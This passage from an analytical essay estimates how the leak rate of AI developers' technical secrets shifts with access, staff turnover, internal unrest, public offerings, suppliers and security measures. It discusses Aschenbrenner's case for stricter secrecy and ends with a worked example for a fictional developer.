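Each factor multiplies the leak rate, so a factor of 2 doubles it. The chance of a leak depends just as much on the length of the period. At 0.5 leaks a year, the chance of at least one is 39% over a year and 12% over three months.

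Nobody has measured these factors for AI developers. The evidence is expert opinion and a few cases, which usually show whether a factor raises or lowers the leak rate but seldom by how much.

### The number of people and the form of the secret

If everyone who knows a secret is equally unlikely to reveal it, the leak rate is proportional to the number of people who know it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also hold that the risk rises with the number of employees and contractors who work with an insight, but this is their expert judgement, and they don't estimate how much it rises.

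The number of people who could leak a secret depends on how it might get out. Only people who have learned a method can describe it to someone else, but anyone with access to a file can copy it. At OpenAI, many people had such access. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November 2026, the company kept most of its code in a single repository. The repository's complexity may once have deterred some would-be thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a company's own coding assistants might also show restricted information to staff who aren't cleared for it. OpenAI says the repository contains neither its model weights nor critical details of its models.

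Wide access also gives outsiders more accounts to target. The security firm Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and reached the repository. This was an intrusion rather than a leak, but giving fewer accounts access would reduce both risks.

The form of the secret also matters, since a parameter count, which fits in a sentence, is easier to leak than a model's weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Three of the six confirmed and probable leaks since 2023 concern architecture or size, and none involves the weights of a closed flagship model. This is fairly good evidence that small secrets leak more often, even though a theft of weights could stay hidden. A forecaster should account for form by using the base rate for that class of secret,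 because adding a separate factor would count the same effect twice.

### Staff who change employers

Engineers who join a rival take what they remember with them. Employers in California can't forbid such moves, so an engineer there can leave one developer on Friday and start at another on Monday. The engineer must still keep the old employer's information confidential, but that employer can't hear what the engineer says at the new job.

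Staff often move between AI developers, and some return to a former employer. Kahn and Goldman (2026) report in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* that three members of the founding team at Thinking Machines Lab returned to OpenAI. Another co-founder had already gone to Meta. In August 2026, The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* reported a wave of departures from Google, including some to Anthropic and OpenAI.

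Neither article reports that anyone took secrets. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not realise which parts of their knowledge are proprietary, and their experts thought even the least capable class of attacker could exploit former employees. There is therefore a strong case that job changes increase leaks of methods people carry in memory, though by an unknown amount. The case is weak for leaks to the press, because nobody has publicly traced any of the known technical ones to a job change.

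### Demand from outside and discontent inside

People who are asked about a secret more often have more chances to reveal it. Leaks clustered in 2023, the year GPT-4 was released, which is moderate evidence that the leak rate is higher around the launch of an important model with a secret design and lower around a routine update.

Discontent gives employees a reason to answer reporters' questions. Google reorganised its AI division in August 2026, and most of the staff learned of the change as it became public. *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, another Reuters report, published in The Indian Express, draws on interviews with seven people familiar with the development of Gemini. Two people told Reuters that Google had delayed its new flagship model by two months after internal tests showed it still trailed rivals in areas such as coding.

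That is an unpublished test result, though a vague one. Counting it as a probable leak would raise the total since 2023 from six to seven and the average from 0.31 to 0.36 per lab-year.

Unrest can also produce leaks with no technical content. In June 2026, for example, the New York Times published messages that Anthropic staff had written in the days after the US government suddenly restricted foreigners' access to the company's newest models. Staff were complaining about the confusion, and NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused* quotes them asking each other what to tell clients.

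A serious disagreement does not always end in a leak. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) mentions David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's safety staff, who resigned in September and criticised the company under his own name in The Atlantic. Reporters also call more people when a company is in trouble, so it is hard to tell how much of any rise in leaks comes from unhappy staff and how much from reporters asking. It is reasonable to multiply the leak rate by a factor above 1 during an upheaval, but the evidence that upheavals increase leaks of technical secrets is weak.

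### Shares and public offerings

Employees who hold equity and expect to become rich when the company goes public have good reason not to risk being fired for leaking before then. That reason weakens once they can sell their shares, and some will leave.

A public offering also creates new readers for confidential information. Anthropic applied on 26 October 2026 to list its shares on Nasdaq, according to Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026), and its prospectus had leaked weeks earlier. An offering probably raises the leak rate more for financial documents than for training methods.

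An expected offering can also affect other companies. Kahn and Goldman link staff moves to the money that employees hope to make when OpenAI and Anthropic go public, as does The Straits Times. Anthropic's offering might therefore make its own staff more careful while drawing in people who know Google's methods. With so little evidence, a forecaster has no good reason to move this factor far from 1.

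### Testers, suppliers and cloud partners

Giving outside organisations access adds people whom the developer can't supervise directly. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same kind of access to internal systems as employees, but told staff not to share model architectures with them.

Chip makers and cloud companies may learn technical facts through their work, since they need to know what hardware a model runs on. Nvidia's slide with a 1.8-trillion-parameter model may be an example. There is stronger evidence of leaks through other suppliers. Scale AI exposed several developers' training instructions, and Cathedral's researchers reached Anthropic's staff messages through flaws in other companies' business software. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic switched off the affected services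 until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws.

These events were an accident and an intrusion. They justify a higher estimate for all disclosures through suppliers, but are weak evidence of how often a supplier's employee leaks on purpose.

### Protective measures

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for algorithmic insights. Each level includes the measures below it and should stop a more capable attacker:

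| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures | Cost to everyday work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection; monitoring software on important devices | Minimal |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Sharing research only with teams that need it; exit procedures; security training; whistleblower protection | Minimal |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Lists of named people for each project; no personal devices or removable storage; limits on screen capture; behavioural monitoring | Noticeable |
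| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Two-person access; travel rules; review of publications and social media; screening at the door | High |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated buildings; no remote work; nobody working on two of the most secret projects | Severe |

The framework's protection against a determined insider begins at level 3. It lists whistleblower protection as a security measure at level 2, which fits the argument that good reporting channels prevent some leaks. It doesn't estimate how many leaks any measure would prevent.

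A canary trap, a level 4 measure, can make a leaked figure wrong even when it comes from a real insider. The company plants false information to find out who passes it on, for instance by giving each group a slightly different number. No developer is known to have done this with a model's size, but the possibility is another reason to prefer two independent sources to one precise document.

#### Restricting access

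OpenAI has adopted some level 3 measures. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company used "information tenting", which limits each project to people with specific clearance. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models* gives the example of o1, which staff could discuss only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI also introduced biometric locks and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft by Chinese AI* (2025) adds that OpenAI vetted staff more closely.

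OpenAI reportedly sped up its tightening of internal security after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained the model on answers from OpenAI's own models. Limiting which employees can see a project can't prevent that kind of copying, because anyone can collect answers through the public service. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was not responding to a particular breach.

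Tenting may have worked, since OpenAI had no known technical leaks in 2024 or 2025. But the other four developers had no confirmed or probable technical leaks in those years either, and the report on Astra appeared after the stricter rules had been in place for more than a year. Reuters' account of the shared repository also suggests that tenting did not fully restrict access.

All three companies made changes in 2026. NDTV reports that in August OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. In November it announced more internal security work, this time with Cathedral, and offered outsiders up to $172,000 for reporting an exceptional flaw. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* quotes the announcement.

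Anthropic postponed training its next flagship model from November 2026 to January 2027. According to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, the company wanted to better protect the weights against theft and improve its control of the model's behaviour. Google's best-documented measure is the non-disparagement terms that many staff at its DeepMind laboratory in London have signed.

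#### Monitoring, departures and punishment

Monitoring lowers the leak rate much more for weights and code than for a parameter count, because software can block a storage device or flag a large upload but can't detect a conversation in a restaurant. It may fail even when files are copied, as it did when Google's software recorded Linwei Ding's uploads without raising an alarm.

Exit procedures have similar limits. Departing employees still remember confidential information after the company takes back their laptops, closes their accounts and reminds them what they may not reveal.

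Dismissals and lawsuits are supposed to deter the remaining employees from leaking. How well they do depends on the size of the penalty and how likely employees think they are to get caught. Suppose an employee would lose $2 million in shares if caught and thinks there is a 5% chance the company would identify them. The expected loss is $100,000, which should discourage gossip. It might not stop someone who believes the public is in danger, or someone a rival has offered far more money.

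The actual chance that a leaker gets caught is unknown. Nobody has publicly identified the source of any of the four probable or confirmed technical leaks to the press, which concern GPT-4, PaLM 2, Q* and Astra. Four cases are too few to rule out a chance of public identification as high as about 53%. Companies may also have found some sources without announcing it.

Punishing leakers can lead staff to leak in person instead of in writing, and a company will then find fewer leaks even if the same number occur. The evidence that punishment deters leaks is therefore weak, and a forecaster should lower an estimate of the leak rate only slightly, if at all, after a developer fires someone for leaking.

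### Aschenbrenner's argument and the cost of secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for much stricter protection in Situational Awareness, an essay series he published in June 2024, after OpenAI had dismissed him. He wrote that thousands of people across the leading developers had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. He also wrote that engineers talked at parties and that passers-by could look through the office windows. He argued that only dozens of people at a company need the details of a given breakthrough, few enough for it to vet and monitor closely.

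Leopold Aschenbrenner expected stolen methods to be worth at least as much to China as a tenfold increase in computing power. In June 2024, he predicted that key breakthroughs on the way to AGI would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026 without a publicly documented case, though successful spying could well stay hidden.

Other insiders have since supported part of Aschenbrenner's description. NDTV cites five people familiar with the matter who said staff had warned OpenAI's leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT appeared. Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo was titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

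Aschenbrenner cites trading firms as evidence that private companies can keep such secrets. People at those firms told him that an hour's conversation could destroy their employer's advantage, yet the firms stay ahead. The comparison is imperfect because trading firms outside California can often keep departing employees from joining competitors for months.

His answer to the complaint about lost speed is that American developers would do better to keep all the benefit of research at 90% of today's pace than none of it at full pace. The comparison assumes that rivals steal everything without the new measures and nothing with them. More generally, the advantage a country keeps is

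research speed × share of secrets kept.

If stricter rules slow research by 10% but raise the share kept secret from 50% to 80%, the advantage rises from 0.50 to 0.72. If companies already keep 90% secret and the same slowdown raises that to 95%, the advantage falls from 0.90 to about 0.86. The disagreement over stricter rules is therefore mostly about how much leaks today, which nobody knows.

Aschenbrenner recognised that a company that tightened security alone might lose out, because it would be slowed down while the whole country benefited. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, made the same point on X, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

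Tighter security can slow research. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. It also mentions concern that fear of espionage could turn into suspicion of the many AI engineers of Asian descent. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that the strictest measures would be effective and expensive, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense.

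Secrecy also reduces outside scrutiny. Excluding outside testers lowers the risk of a leak, but it leaves fewer people who might notice a dangerous flaw.

Non-disparagement terms can keep employees silent about danger. Actualno's *Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите от изкуствения*, which relays a Washington Post report, describes a meeting at which dozens of DeepMind employees discussed such terms. It is unclear whether Google would or could enforce them, but one employee said the aim was to intimidate people either way. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration among the staff. A ban on criticism does little to protect technical secrets, which confidentiality agreements already cover. It may even backfire, since the employees took their complaint to a newspaper.

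### A worked adjustment

Suppose developers like the fictional Larkmoor average 0.5 leaks a year for one class of secret. Larkmoor now halves the number of people with access, from 500 to 250. Staff dislike the new rules, and the share who leave each year doubles from 10% to 20%. Simple multiplication gives

0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 a year.

Halving the number of people with access and doubling turnover cancel out only if every leak comes from someone who has left. Larkmoor loses 50 people with access a year both before and after the change (10% of 500 and 20% of 250), so the risk from leavers stays the same while the risk from current staff halves. Doubling turnover by itself multiplies the leak rate by 1.1 if leavers caused a tenth of the leaks before, and by 1.5 if they caused half.

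The factor for access is also uncertain. It is 0.5 if the people who lost access were as likely to leak as those who kept it, but it might be 0.9 if most of the people who lost access had never looked at the secret.

| Assumption | Access factor | Turnover factor | Leaks a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally likely to leak; leavers cause a tenth of leaks | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.28 | 24% |
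| Everyone equally likely to leak; leavers cause half | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 31% |
| Those who lost access rarely leaked; leavers cause half | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.68 | 49% |
| Those who lost access rarely leaked; leavers cause all | 0.9 | 2 | 0.90 | 59% |

All four rows describe the same two changes at Larkmoor. The upper rows are more plausible for leaks to reporters if current staff are the usual sources. Staff who leave probably matter more when methods reach rivals, so the lower rows deserve more weight for those leaks.

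The highest result is a little over three times the lowest, even if we treat the starting rate as exact. If the starting rate of 0.5 a year came from two leaks in four years, its 95% interval would run from 0.06 to 1.8, a thirtyfold range. More careful reasoning about access and turnover can't remove that uncertainty. Each further factor, such as a public offering or a dispute over safety, would widen the range of results again unless someone had measured its effect.
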